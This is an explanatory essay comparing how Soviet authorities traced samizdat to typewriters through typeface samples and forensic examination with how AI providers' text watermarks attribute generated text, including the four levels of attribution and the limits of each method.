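# Soviet typewriter tracing and the attribution of AI-generated text by watermark

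## What it means to trace a text to its source

Source attribution means establishing which machine, model, account or person a text came from. Soviet security agencies kept samples of typing from known machines and could sometimes link an anonymous page to a typewriter by comparing it with the samples. Some companies that run AI language models now build a watermark into their text, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but the holder of a secret key can detect. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its version in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Both companies were responding to European Union law, and Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reported that OpenAI's mark would go into material generated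 in the EU. Whether a watermark can link an AI-written text to its origin depends a good deal on what "origin" means.

### Samizdat and the typewriter

Samizdat was uncensored writing that people in the Soviet Union copied and passed on privately. The word joins the Russian for "self" to a shortened form of "publishing house", mocking the names of state publishers. *Collecting Contingency* (Telfer, 2024), a thesis on samizdat as a form of printing, dates the classic period from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, with the 1960s especially busy. People circulated books that state publishers had banned, censored or refused, along with journals, letters and manifestos. Participants ranged from political dissidents and religious minorities to reform-minded members of the Communist Party. Plenty of samizdat had no political content, since the censors also held back detective stories and science fiction.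 Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US Congress, collected 6,607 samizdat items, 62% of them political and 20% religious, but it generally left out literary works, so those figures overstate the political share.

The typewriter became the main tool mostly because the alternatives were worse. The state owned the presses. When photocopiers arrived, the KGB, the Soviet security service, required authorisation to use them, though people could get round that by bribing an employee. Private citizens could own a typewriter, and they could make several copies at once by stacking carbon paper between thin pages so that each keystroke printed through the whole stack. In one song, the dissident poet Alexander Galich praises the Erika, an East German portable, for making four copies, and says that four is enough. Four were enough because readers passed the copies on within circles they trusted,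 and some readers typed new ones. Telfer notes that texts often gained handwritten revisions as they circulated.

The criminal law made all this dangerous. Article 70 of the criminal code of the Russian republic, the largest in the Soviet Union, punished "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" with up to seven years' imprisonment for a first offence. It covered making, keeping or spreading anti-Soviet literature with intent to undermine or weaken Soviet power, so a typist could be as guilty as an author. In the summer of 1961 the authorities arrested several regulars of the open-air poetry readings on Moscow's Mayakovsky Square and charged them under Article 70, which ended most of the early samizdat magazines. Prosecutors brought the same charge against the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, whom the KGB arrested in 1965. They also used other articles. A court convicted the poet Joseph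 Brodsky, whose verse circulated in samizdat, of "social parasitism".

An anonymous typed page could be evidence of a crime, and the shapes of its letters were one of the few clues an investigator could start with.

### How a language model writes

A typewriter contributes nothing to the wording of a page. A language model supplies the wording itself, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Lecture notes from MIT by Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang (2026), *Watermarking for Generative Models*, set the procedure out as a short loop. The model takes the user's prompt π and the tokens x₁, …, xₜ that it has produced so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

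pₜ₊₁ = M(π, x₁, …, xₜ)

The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" is a very unlikely continuation, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 45% and "overcast" 35%, with the rest spread over other words. Over many runs, it would produce each word about that often, and few readers would care whether they got "grey" or "overcast". Other positions allow only one word, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

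The software usually draws only from the better candidates. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, the top-scoring token usually comes up most often, and others come up some of the time. Two people who type the same prompt can therefore get differently worded answers. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, point out how unlike human writing this is. Each word has an explicit forecast, fixed by the text so far, and a separate random outcome. A watermark replaces the ordinary random numbers that determine the outcome with numbers computed from the secret key, so that someone with the key can later check whether the words fit.

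### Four levels of attribution

The question "Where did this text come from?" can have at least four true answers, and evidence for one may be no help in establishing another.

| Level | Typed page | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Make or model of typewriter | A language model, or a family of models |
| Machine or provider | The individual typewriter | The company whose model produced the text |
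| Account or owner | The office or household that had the machine | The account that sent the prompt |
| Person | Whoever composed the text, or typed it | Whoever wrote the text or ordered it |

An examiner of typewriting reaches the first level through class characteristics, such as letter design, which all machines of one make or model share. Reaching the second requires individual characteristics, the chips and misalignments of a single machine. According to Muzeum literatury's *Věra Jirousová’s Remington typewriter*, a catalogue entry for a machine once used to produce samizdat, the Czechoslovak State Security examined both letter types and unique defects to try to identify authors and copyists. Bibliographers now use the same features to tell apart different samizdat editions of one work, which requires only the second level, whereas the police wanted to reach the fourth.

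With AI text, the first level is whether a machine wrote the text, and the second is whose machine wrote it. Song and Shahabi treat the second as the stricter test, because a provider that can distinguish its own output from all other text can also distinguish it from human writing. This holds only for a positive result. If Anthropic's detector finds no mark, a person may have written the text, or it may have come from another company's model, with a different key or no watermark.

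Song and Shahabi also give the second level an exact definition. They imagine a ledger, a log of every prompt a provider's model has received and every response it has given. An attribution function R takes any string of text and returns 1 if the ledger makes that string attributable to the provider, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, only exact passages from logged responses count. A watermark detector is then a practical substitute for looking things up in the ledger, and it is good to the extent that its verdicts agree with R. The Soviet equivalent would have been a file copy of every page that anyone typed on any machine, and a collection of typeface samples is a far more modest thing. (Song and Shahabi call the party behind the ledger the text's "owner", by which they mean the provider. The owner of a typewriter corresponds to the account holder, one level further on.)

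Typewriter tracing and watermark attribution are less alike than they look in the table. A typewriter stood in one office or flat, where fairly few people could use it, while anyone who signs up can use a provider's model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company applies the watermark at the model level worldwide, including to output that customers obtain through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For narrowing down suspects, learning that a text came from Claude is therefore closer to learning the make of a typewriter than to finding the individual machine.

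Anthropic writes that nothing in the Claude watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. A provider could design a watermark that carries an account number, or search its own records for the text, but either would be an additional step that could introduce errors.

Tracing a text to an account or to a typewriter's owner does not establish who wrote it. A secretary may have typed someone else's words, or a friend may have borrowed the machine. The longest-running samizdat periodical, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, published 65 issues between 1968 and 1982. Its first editor, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, was also its typist, so identifying the typist would have identified the editor. But the *Chronicle* also asked readers to send in news through the same chain of acquaintances that had brought them their copies, and no typewriter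 match could have identified those contributors.

A watermark is just as poor at distinguishing authorship from production. If someone composes an essay in Russian and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the translation carries the watermark, although the ideas and argument are the person's. Anthropic concedes that detection cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

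The two techniques also address different questions. Soviet investigators knew that a page had been typed on a machine and wanted to identify the person responsible, whereas readers today often have an author's name and suspect that a machine wrote the text. iA's *Nothing to Hide* (2026), an essay by a company that makes writing software, attacks watermarks on these grounds. It warns of an "AI Stasi", after the East German secret police, in which readers use AI tools to check who used AI to write. The complaint concerns only the first two levels, where a finding can harm a writer even if no one has traced the text to an account.

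### Accidental traces and deliberate marks

The letter defects used to trace a typewriter are unintentional. They come from manufacture, wear or a knock, and the examiner has to discover them afterwards. A watermark, by contrast, is deliberately designed before the text is generated.

AI text also has accidental traces. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues call them intrinsic markers and give the frequent em dash as an example; Anthropic mentions that AI models in general often use the word "quietly". Detection software can look for these patterns without help from the company that made the model, but human writing has them too, and many people use em dashes. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues consider false accusations the most worrying kind of error, and they expect the method to become less reliable as model prose becomes more like human prose.

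A deliberate mark such as a watermark depends on the provider's cooperation, because nobody can find one that the provider never added. A typewriter examiner could study any available machine, including an imported Erika, without the manufacturer's approval.

In return, the designer of a mark can control the risk of coincidence. To say how much a chipped letter proves, an examiner has to estimate how many other typewriters have a similar chip, which means knowing something about a great many typewriters. A watermark's key is a random number, so the chance that an unrelated text happens to fit it is a matter of calculation. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state the requirement, which they call soundness, like this: for any fixed text x, the probability over the random choice of key k that the detector wrongly reports a mark must satisfy

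Pr[Detectₖ(x) = 1] ≤ 2^(−λ)

where λ is a number the designer sets. With λ = 20 the limit is a little under one in a million. The guarantee covers a text that has nothing to do with the key, and Song and Shahabi find that too narrow, since people can hardly be expected to have had no contact with watermarked models. Someone who quotes or reworks a chatbot's answer is no longer writing independently of the key.

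### The page and the wording

The typeface on a page can identify only the machine that typed that page, so when a reader of samizdat retyped a text on another machine, the new copy had no typeface link to the first machine. Suppose a text starts as Galich's four copies, four readers each retype it in four copies on their own typewriters, and each of the sixteen people who receive those does the same. There are now 84 copies from 21 typewriters, and only the original four could lead an examiner to the machine where the text began. The other 80 lead to people who copied it, which could still be enough for a prosecution under Article 70.

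A watermark is in the choice of words, so unlike a typewriter's marks, it survives retyping. Poleg, in *AI Can See Your Watermark*, observes that a marked text would still carry its mark if someone copied it by hand onto paper or spray-painted it on a wall. Likewise, all 84 copies of a watermarked samizdat text would have carried the mark, as long as the typists kept to the wording. Poleg also describes the mark as a fixed preference for certain words, but Anthropic's description rules this out. Depending on the preceding words, "grey" may be favored in one sentence and "overcast" in the next.

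A complete rewrite of a Claude text removes the watermark, but a typist who rephrases every sentence on the same machine still leaves the same chipped letters on the page. Watermarking also depends on what the text says. A model that writes "2 + 2 =" has only one sensible next token, so there is no choice of tokens in which to embed a watermark, whereas a typed multiplication table can still reveal the faults in a typewriter's numerals.

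Digital text can also carry marks like those on a typed page. When Claude produces an image file, Anthropic attaches a signed note recording that Claude processed it. A screenshot of the image doesn't carry the note, much as a retyped page didn't keep the original's typeface.

Wording also carries accidental traces, which can reveal more about a text's source than any current watermark. The San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reported on a test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished political column. Piper was logged out and using a private browser window, and the model named her almost immediately. This is attribution at the fourth level, directly from the text to the person, without a register or a mark. However, Piper has published a great deal, and one writer's tests do not show how often a model would identify an obscure author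 or confidently name the wrong one.

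## How Soviet authorities collected typeface samples

To trace an anonymous page by a flaw such as a chipped character, the Soviet authorities needed typeface samples from known machines and a record of where each machine was. A letter from 1973 and a memoir from 2001 describe how officials obtained the samples, but they disagree about how long the practice had been going on and whom it covered.

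### The Lithuanian letter of 1973

Early in 1973 some district and city executive committees in Soviet Lithuania, the local arms of government, told offices, farms, other organisations and religious communities to send in typeface samples from all their typewriters. The wording of one such letter survives because LKB Kronika printed it. (The name abbreviates the Lithuanian title of the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, an underground periodical and a different publication from Moscow's *Chronicle of Current Events*.)

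The letter set a deadline of 22 March. The committee enclosed a text, and the head of the office, plant or farm had to supply "two original copies" of it from each typewriter, on a standard sheet of paper, along with the machine's brand name and serial number. The demand also covered privately owned typewriters. If a machine was broken, away for repair or otherwise unable to produce a sample, the committee still wanted to know about it.

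Most of these details would have helped someone compare typefaces. When everyone types the same text, the same letters appear in the same order on every sheet. "Original" presumably ruled out carbon copies, which blur the fine damage on a letter. The serial number tied a sheet to one machine, whereas an office's name alone might have left several possibilities. The list of broken typewriters made it harder to avoid sending a sample by claiming that a machine didn't work. LKB Kronika does not explain why the committees wanted two copies. One may have stayed in the district while the other went to Vilnius, but that is a guess.

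Collection was weakest for privately owned typewriters. A farm manager could find the farm's own typewriters in the inventory but had no list of those workers kept at home, so the committee depended on owners to come forward, and anyone who typed samizdat had good reason not to. An owner could also have typed the text on a friend's machine and written down the wrong serial number, since the letter didn't provide for an official to inspect the typewriter or watch the typing.

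The samples went to the executive committee, and the letter did not mention the KGB. LKB Kronika called it "clear to everyone" that the secret police needed them. This was a sensible inference, because a district council has little use for typing samples. *KGB operatyvinių-techninių priemonių taikymas prieš antisovietinio pasipriešinimo dalyvius* (Burinskaitė, 2025), a study of the KGB's technical methods against the Lithuanian resistance, lists typewritten texts among the things KGB specialists examined, along with paper, glue, ink and pencil. The specialists paid particular attention to anonymous documents and samizdat. The Lithuanian KGB already had a forensic section before 1959, when it combined its technical sections into one department.

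### Why the authorities asked openly

LKB Kronika gave several reasons for the KGB's collection of typeface samples, and put the most stress on intimidating everyone. Lithuanian Catholics had been complaining to government agencies about restrictions on religion. Officials treated the complaints as slander, and LKB Kronika believed the KGB wanted to find out who was organising them. Typeface samples could help even when a complaint was signed, because petitions from several parishes typed on one typewriter would suggest a common organiser. LKB Kronika also assumed that the KGB wanted to know how people were typing multiple copies of religious literature.

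The editors were not neutral and had no access to the KGB's reasoning, but the form of the demand fits their interpretation. If the KGB had only wanted to catch typists, it could have had an informer type a few lines on an office machine after hours. Instead, the committees told farm managers and parish priests that they were collecting samples, which gave anyone with something to hide time to move the typewriter. This was a clumsy way to identify typists, but it could make people think twice before copying out a prayer book, even if nobody ever looked at the samples.

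Burinskaitė takes a similar view of the KGB's technical surveillance in general. Its main purpose was to gather information, but she thinks that spreading fear and mutual distrust probably mattered no less. Officers sometimes photographed people openly to unsettle them. She also notes that former resisters, according to their memoirs, sensed the surveillance and carried on, though under some strain.

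The KGB may still have needed samples for its investigations. Patryliak (2015) published the 1969 annual report of the KGB in Ukraine in *1969 рік в Радянській Україні очима КДБ*. That year the KGB received 809 anonymous letters that it considered anti-Soviet, slanderous or threatening, and it wanted to trace their authors. It also counted 151 incidents of leaflet distribution, involving 1,817 copies in all. Many of the letters may have been handwritten, and typeface samples would not have helped to trace those.

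### Mikoyan's account

The other description comes from Sergo Mikoyan, a historian and editor in Moscow whose father, Anastas, had been one of the Soviet Union's leading statesmen. In *Eroding the Soviet “Culture of Secrecy”*, Mikoyan (2001) recalled that offices and stores had to give their local KGB branch a sheet showing the typeface of every typewriter they had. He wrote that the KGB could use these sheets to determine the origin of any typed text.

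Mikoyan mentions the typewriter rule while discussing the photocopier rules of the early 1960s, and places it "decades earlier". By his account, the authorities were routinely collecting samples long before 1973. LKB Kronika's editors wrote about the practice as if it were news. They asked why the security organs had taken an interest in typewriters, and the only precedent they mentioned was from the Stalinist period, when all typewriter owners had to register their machines with government agencies.

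Mikoyan's dates need care. Lezina, in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, a history that draws largely on KGB and government regulations, dates the creation of the KGB to March 1954, so sheets that offices submitted decades before the early 1960s must have gone to one of its predecessors. Mikoyan also credits the early photocopier rules partly to the KGB's Fifth Directorate, which he says was responsible for ideology. According to Lezina, the Fifth Directorate of the 1950s dealt with industrial counterintelligence, and the KGB absorbed it into another directorate in February 1960. The directorate Mikoyan had in mind dates from 1967. These are ordinary slips for someone looking back forty years, and they do not undermine his description of the sheets, but they make him an unreliable source on exactly when the practice started or whether it stopped.

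The two accounts can be reconciled in more than one way. Perhaps the collection lapsed after Stalin's death and some Lithuanian committees revived it. Or it may have continued in Moscow, where Mikoyan worked, without reaching Lithuanian farms and parishes. Or offices may have been submitting sheets all along, and officials extended the requirement to private owners in 1973. That would fit the sources, since Mikoyan mentions only offices and stores, while LKB Kronika complained that officials were trying to control "even private typewriters".

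That last explanation fits the wording of both accounts fairly well, but the 1973 letter asked offices for the brand and serial number of each machine, which a working register would already have contained. The authorities might have been updating old records, since typewriters wear and change hands, or they might equally have been starting from nothing. Neither Mikoyan nor LKB Kronika cites a decree, a police licensing rule or a KGB instruction, any of which could settle the matter. LKB Kronika also attributes the demand to only "some" of the committees, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform rule for the whole Soviet Union.

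### Registration without samples

To trace an anonymous leaflet to a registered typewriter, the police needed samples of type from the registered machines. Registration alone gave them a list of owners and serial numbers, and the leaflet had no serial number on it. Accounts of samizdat often treat registration and sampling as the same thing. *The writers who defied Soviet censors* (2017), for example, says the authorities could often trace intercepted documents because most personal typewriters had to be registered with the state. LKB Kronika's remark about the Stalinist period concerns registration and does not establish that anyone took samples then.

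In Romania, registration could help the authorities control typewriters even without typeface samples. The Romanian rules are also better documented in one respect, since reports from the time identify particular decrees. A decree of 9 July 1950 required owners of typewriters and duplicating machines to register them with the militia, as the ordinary police was called. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), an unevaluated intelligence report, gave the purpose as keeping such equipment away from people the regime did not trust. The authorities meant to stop clandestine leaflets and insulting letters to officials by confiscating typewriters after registering them, which did not require typeface samples.

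On 28 April 1983, a new Romanian decree took effect that required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, an essay from that year, reported that the stated purpose was to prevent people from typing anti-Communist leaflets, much the same aim as in 1950. The government probably would not have ordered everyone to register again if the first register had still been complete and in use.

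One of the clearest archival traces of typeface sampling comes from Poland. The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), which keeps the files of the communist security services, holds a 148-page folder from 1981 titled *Próbki czcionek maszyn do pisania i powielaczy* ("type samples of typewriters and duplicators"). That year, a brigade of border troops in the Carpathians sent samples from its machines to the military security section responsible for the interior ministry's units in Nowy Sącz. The folder shows that a communist security service collected and filed samples from a whole organisation. But these machines belonged to the state and were used by units under military discipline, so samples were far easier to get from them than from machines in private flats.

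### The sheet from the factory

A common claim is that Soviet factories typed a sample on every new typewriter and sent it to the KGB before the machine reached a shop. This goes further than either Mikoyan or LKB Kronika. If so, the KGB would have had samples from Soviet-made typewriters even when their owners did not report them.

The claim that the KGB had a typeface sample of every typewriter from the factory is unproven, but there is some evidence that factories made such samples. Shipilov (2026), in *1956 Moskva 4 Serial # 6553*, describes a portable typewriter in his collection that still has its original papers, including a control sheet with imprints of its type. The Portable Typewriter Factory in Moscow finished the machine on 17 March 1956, and the Central Universal Store sold it a week later for 1,050 roubles. The factory therefore made a sample of at least one new typewriter,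 but the sheet went to the buyer. A manufacturer has good reason to test the type before selling a typewriter and to show the customer the result. The factory could have typed a second sheet for the KGB, but nothing in the surviving papers suggests that it did.

The shop assistant wrote the date, brand, serial number and price on the sales receipt and signed it. Shipilov's description mentions no name or address for the buyer, so the receipt would not have led anyone from the typewriter to its owner. The assistant also got the serial number wrong, probably because the metal casing hid part of it. The receipt had 5553 instead of 6553, so a clerk who copied it into a register would have recorded a different typewriter.

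Mikoyan may have meant "stores" that sold typewriters, in which case the KGB would have had sheets for new machines at the point of sale. Or he may have meant only that shops, like offices, had to submit samples from the typewriters they used themselves. Even if shops submitted samples from the machines they sold, some typewriters would have bypassed the system, such as his own family's, which his father had received as a gift at the East German factory that made it.

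### First Departments and photocopiers

Soviet institutions already had secrecy units, called First Departments from 1965, that could have handled the sheets. Lezina describes them as present almost everywhere. Ministries, universities and defence plants had them, and so did bakeries, dairies and clothing factories, because even mundane enterprises dealt with classified papers and had to keep them separate from ordinary ones. The KGB supervised the First Departments, which received, registered, copied, distributed and stored secret documents and checked that employees followed the rules. Typists who worked on secret material needed a security clearance, as did engineers and laboratory assistants.

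It is unclear whether the First Departments collected the samples, though they could easily have taken a page from each typewriter in the building and passed the pages on. Lezina's list of the departments' duties does not include typeface samples, and Mikoyan does not say who in an office prepared the sheets. The 1973 letter was a request to the head of the organisation for samples to be sent to the executive committee, so it appears to have bypassed the First Department. One practical reason may be that the committees also wanted samples from religious communities and private owners, who had no First Department.

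According to the report that Patryliak published, the KGB carried out 950 inspections of workplace secrecy arrangements in Ukraine in 1969 and held 125 seminars for the staff of the secrecy units. The inspections could have included searches for unsampled typewriters, but that would also need documentary evidence.

Typeface samples helped the police after a text had been typed, while the photocopier rules were meant to prevent unauthorised copying. This was practical because photocopiers were expensive and kept in a few supervised rooms. When Mikoyan wanted to copy articles for *Latin America*, the magazine he edited, he needed the signature of the institute's director or a deputy. His superiors eventually let him sign the forms himself.

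In practice, people got around the rule. Some at the institute bribed the staff of the printing section to copy philosophy by Nikolai Berdyaev and poems by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky. When the director found out, he gave strict orders against it, which Mikoyan writes mainly raised the price of a bribe. The KGB also tested printing offices by sending operatives to talk their way in without a pass. They often succeeded, and their superiors then came to reproach the staff for lack of vigilance. Since the authorities had this much trouble guarding a few large machines in official buildings, they are unlikely to have kept a perfect record of portable typewriters, which people could carry home.

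Restrictions on copying equipment lasted into the final years of the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms allowed people to form private cooperatives, but these were still barred from manufacturing duplicating and copying equipment, according to *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* (1990), a list from David Lane's book on Soviet society under perestroika.

### How complete was the register?

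Some writers doubt that typewriter tracing worked. Jury, in *Networking before the internet samizdat*, argues that typewriters were hard to trace because the American brand Underwood had a monopoly in the Soviet Union. People did use "underwood" as a nickname for samizdat, but the monopoly is doubtful because Galich's song mentions an Erika, and a Moscow factory built Shipilov's portable. Even a monopoly would have made only the class characteristics useless for tracing, and a typeface sample also preserves each machine's individual characteristics.

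Foreign typewriters were a more serious difficulty because they might never have passed through a Soviet factory or shop. After leaflets appeared in Sverdlovsk on 7 November 1969, the KGB collected 60 copies and worked out that they had been typed on a foreign-made portable, according to KGB files that Mitrokhin recorded in *Tracking down writers of anonymous letters and leaflets, 1957-74* (2007).

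Documents that could show how much the register covered may no longer exist. *LPSR VDK kartotēku raksturojums*, a description of the Latvian KGB's card indexes, says that in September and November 1990 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, ordered officers to destroy all files on political counterintelligence and all material classed as "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" by the end of the year. Typeface samples that the KGB had filed with such cases would have fallen under those orders. Burinskaitė reports that the technical department's surviving collection in Lithuania consists of equipment specifications and contains no information about the department's actual work.

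The same Latvian description also covers the KGB's index of informers, which is far better documented than the typewriter samples. An officer had to submit the cards within 48 hours of recruiting someone. Instructions from Moscow set out how to record informers, and the cards of those the KGB had dropped normally stayed in the alphabetical index for at least five years. The index still holds 7,998 cards. Nobody can yet give a comparable figure for typewriters, or say how often the authorities replaced old samples.

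The gaps matter even when a search of the register produces a match. Suppose a town has 1,000 typewriters and the KGB holds samples from 700 of them. (These numbers are invented.) A leaflet shows a combination of faults that one typewriter in 500 would have by chance, and exactly one sample on file shows the same combination. If every typewriter in town was equally likely to be the source before the search, and the samples are accurate, the probability that the leaflet came from the machine on file is

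1 / (1 + u × p) = 1 / (1 + 300 × 1/500) ≈ 0.63

where u is the number of typewriters without a sample and p is the share of typewriters that would show those faults by chance. With samples from all 1,000 machines, u would be zero and the single match would settle the question. An examiner comparing the two sheets would see exactly the same thing in both cases. The difference lies entirely in the 300 typewriters that nobody sampled, and a KGB officer who believed the register to be complete would have been far too confident.

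An AI provider that watermarks its text does not need to collect samples, so users cannot avoid collection by claiming that a machine is away for repair. Coverage of one provider's marked output can be close to complete, which no Soviet official could have achieved for typewriters. Unmarked text, such as the output of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs without the provider, cannot be traced by watermark, just as a page from an unsampled typewriter could not be matched to a sample on file.

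A correct match with the sample sheet from a Lithuanian farm would also have given the KGB an address, whereas a watermark key by itself identifies only the provider.

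## How an examiner matches a typed page to a machine

An examiner compares an anonymous typed page with a typeface sample from a known machine to decide whether one typewriter produced both. The examiner usually determines the make and model first, then looks for marks particular to the individual machine.

*Криминалистика* ("Criminalistics"; Зицер, Терзиев and colleagues, 1938), a textbook for law students and working investigators, describes the Soviet method. Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief prosecutor at Stalin's show trials, edited it, and A. I. Vinberg wrote the part on typewriting. The KGB's laboratories may have worked from other instructions. SWGDOC (2013), a working group of American document examiners, published a fuller procedure that agrees with Vinberg's on most of the steps.

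### Finding the make and model

On most typewriters the carriage moves the same distance after every character, so an "i" takes up as much space as an "m". The examiner measures that distance over a long stretch of typing, because the differences between makes can be tiny. A difference of 0.05 mm is invisible between two letters but grows to 3 mm over sixty.

The examiner next compares the letter designs. The Joint Publications Research Service's *A Study on the Identification of Systems in Typewriters* (1960) is an American translation of a guide by Josef Haas, a police commissioner in Stuttgart. It covers the small type called Elite, which almost one typewriter in five had by then. The user first classifies the letters "g", "w" and "m" to find a group of type designs, then checks the other letters that differ most within that group until one design is left. A table lists the typewriters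 that had that design, with their spacing and years. Some of the distinctions are very fine. Two versions of "w" differ only in the angle formed by their long strokes, which is less than 22° in one and more than 25° in the other. Haas recommended enlarging the typing tenfold and projecting it onto tracings of the standard forms.

His key was no help with Cyrillic. Vinberg thought catalogues of typewriter designs would make the work easier, and regretted that Soviet examiners did not yet use them. Examiners were supposed to know the common makes, such as Underwood, Remington, Erika and the Soviet Leningrad, and to compare the letters in photographs enlarged two to four times.

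Spacing and letter design are class characteristics, so they can only narrow down the possible machines. Even the make can stay uncertain, because manufacturers bought type from the same suppliers. Vinberg complained about this as early as 1938, and Haas found one design from the Berlin firm Ransmayer-Rodrian on a great many makes. Moryan, of a US Army laboratory, makes the same point in *Cause of Typewriter Printwheel Damage Observed in the Questioned Document*. Reference collections also have gaps. Barely 3% of the 3,000 samples Haas worked from came from typewriters built before 1930.

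Class characteristics are much more useful for ruling out a machine than for identifying it. For example, a typewriter that can only type ten letters to the inch did not produce a page with twelve.

### Finding the individual machine

In a traditional typewriter each letter sits on the end of a metal arm, the typebar, which swings up and strikes an inked ribbon against the paper. The arms bend and work loose, and the metal letters chip. Vinberg considered it beyond dispute that every typewriter gains individual characteristics as it ages, through use, uneven care and repairs.

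Many of these are faults of position. A letter may land too high or too far left, lean to one side, or print more heavily along one edge. The examiner measures these faults by laying a transparent ruled plate over the typing, which makes it obvious when a letter is a fraction of a millimetre off the line. When several letters are out of place, the whole line looks unsteady, and Vinberg called this a "dancing" line. Other faults are in the metal type, such as a dent, a break in a curve, or a missing serif (the small stroke that finishes a letter).

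The examiner then has to check that each fault belongs to the machine. If "р" never prints in a document, the typewriter is probably the cause. If it is missing once, the typist may have skipped it or the ribbon may have been torn. A defective mechanism or a poor typist can make letters run together. Dirt can also mislead the examiner, because ink, dust and paper fibres collect in the hollows of "о", "а", "6" and "8" and make them print as blobs until somebody cleans the type. According to Vinberg, the type was usually cleaned twice a month, so a clogged letter might link two pages typed in the same week but not two typed a month apart.

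SWGDOC divides defects into fixed, transient and progressive, and warns that some features can be class characteristics on one model and individual characteristics on another. For instance, if a manufacturing fault shortened the same serif on a batch of type, every typewriter fitted with type from that batch would have the short serif. An examiner who had seen only one of those typewriters could easily mistake the short serif for damage.

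### Taking comparison samples

If investigators can get hold of the typewriter, they collect new samples typed on it. Vinberg wanted the full text of the anonymous page, typed from dictation, and a separate sheet with the whole alphabet in capitals and small letters, the numerals and the punctuation. The paper had to be the same kind as the page's, and the ribbon had to be the same colour and about as worn, since a fresh ribbon prints a damaged letter differently from an old one. The investigator certified which machine had produced each sample, who had typed it and when. Vinberg insisted that the suspect, not an office typist, do the typing.

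SWGDOC also advises the examiner to swap the typewriter's ribbon for another of the same kind if possible, because the original may still hold readable text. On a manual machine, it has the examiner type the keyboard with heavy, medium and light pressure to show whether a faint edge is a defect or the result of a soft touch. One of its exercises puts an "n" or "h" between all the other letters, as in "nanbncnd". The straight strokes on either side make it easy to see whether a letter leans or sits off the line.

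The sheets that Lithuanian committees demanded in 1973 were poor samples by these standards. Everyone typed the same text, but chose their own ribbon, paper and force. An investigator could still use such a sheet to pick out a likely typewriter, then take proper samples from that machine.

Vinberg had the examiner discard the samples that plainly did not fit and study the rest under magnification. Finally, the examiner photographed the same word from both documents and laid one transparency over the other. Vinberg regarded words that coincided at every point as indisputable proof of a match. This is too strong, because words typed on two well-kept machines with type from the same factory could coincide almost as closely. The overlay's value therefore depends on the defects in the chosen word.

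### Carbon copies, wear and repairs

Samizdat was harder to examine than an ordinary business letter because most surviving pages were carbon copies. Vinberg wrote that under a magnifying glass, a character typed through carbon paper has jagged edges surrounded by tiny coloured dots, while one typed directly has clean outlines. This blurring can hide a chipped serif. Faults of position should survive copying better, since a character that lands too high on the top sheet also lands too high on the sheets beneath. The examiner can take comparison samples through carbon paper too, which SWGDOC suggests doing with the ribbon disengaged.

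Wear makes the date of a sample important. Suppose a page from 1970 has an intact "к", and a sample from 1973 has a chipped one. The same machine could have typed both if the damage happened in between. If instead the 1970 page has the chip and the 1973 sample does not, either the page came from another typewriter or someone replaced the letter. Vinberg therefore told investigators to find out whether anyone had repaired the machine since the date of the page, and what the repair involved. He and SWGDOC also recommend collecting ordinary papers typed on the machine at about the same time as the page. An office would have many of these on file, but a private owner might have none. A register with one old sheet per machine would become less useful every year as the type wore.

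Wear can also help to date a page. If an examiner has a run of dated letters from one typewriter, and a defect first appears in those from May, a document dated January that shows the defect is suspect.

Replaced type can mislead an examiner about the make. Haas advised caution with numerals, especially on foreign typewriters, because the numerals often no longer matched the machine's original type.

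### Stating a conclusion

One unexplained difference is enough to separate two typewriters, even if twenty features of their letter design agree, because those agreements may show only that the machines are the same model. SWGDOC allows an identification when there is significant agreement and no unexplained difference, and an elimination when there is a significant difference at any stage. Otherwise, the examiner can give a qualified opinion, with the reasons for the doubt, or report that no conclusion is possible. A laboratory manual from the City of San Diego requires four things to agree before an identification: the size of the type, its design, the horizontal spacing, and a unique combination of identifying features. The first three are class characteristics, so the identification depends on whether the combination is unique, and the examiner cannot check every typewriter in the world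 to confirm that.

The Soviet textbook was stricter about evidence than its editor's reputation might suggest. Зицер and colleagues did not accept comparison by eye as proof in court. They wrote that even a respected specialist's conclusion was open to doubt unless photographs showed the result, and that investigators should resolve such doubts through further inquiries. Soviet courts may not always have held examiners to this standard.

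### How often another machine would match by chance

An examiner identifies a machine by a combination of several defects. A worn "е" alone proves little because many typewriters have one. The rarer the combination, the stronger the identification.

Take an invented example. A page shows three defects, each of which occurs on 1 in 50 machines of the model. If the defects are independent, so that a machine with one of them is no more likely than any other to have the next, the share of machines with all three is

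1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/125,000

Among 20,000 registered machines of that model, the expected number that match by chance is 20,000 / 125,000 = 0.16. If there are another 10,000 machines that nobody sampled, they add 0.08.

Real defects are often not independent. A fall can bend several neighbouring typebars, and a machine that is never serviced will develop faults of all kinds. Suppose that 1 in 50 machines has the first defect, 1 in 5 of those also has the second, and 1 in 5 of those with both has the third. The share of machines with all three is then 1/50 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/1,250.

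| Invented example | Independent defects | Linked defects |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with all three defects | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Chance matches expected among 20,000 registered machines | 0.16 | 16 |
| Chance matches expected among 10,000 unsampled machines | 0.08 | 8 |

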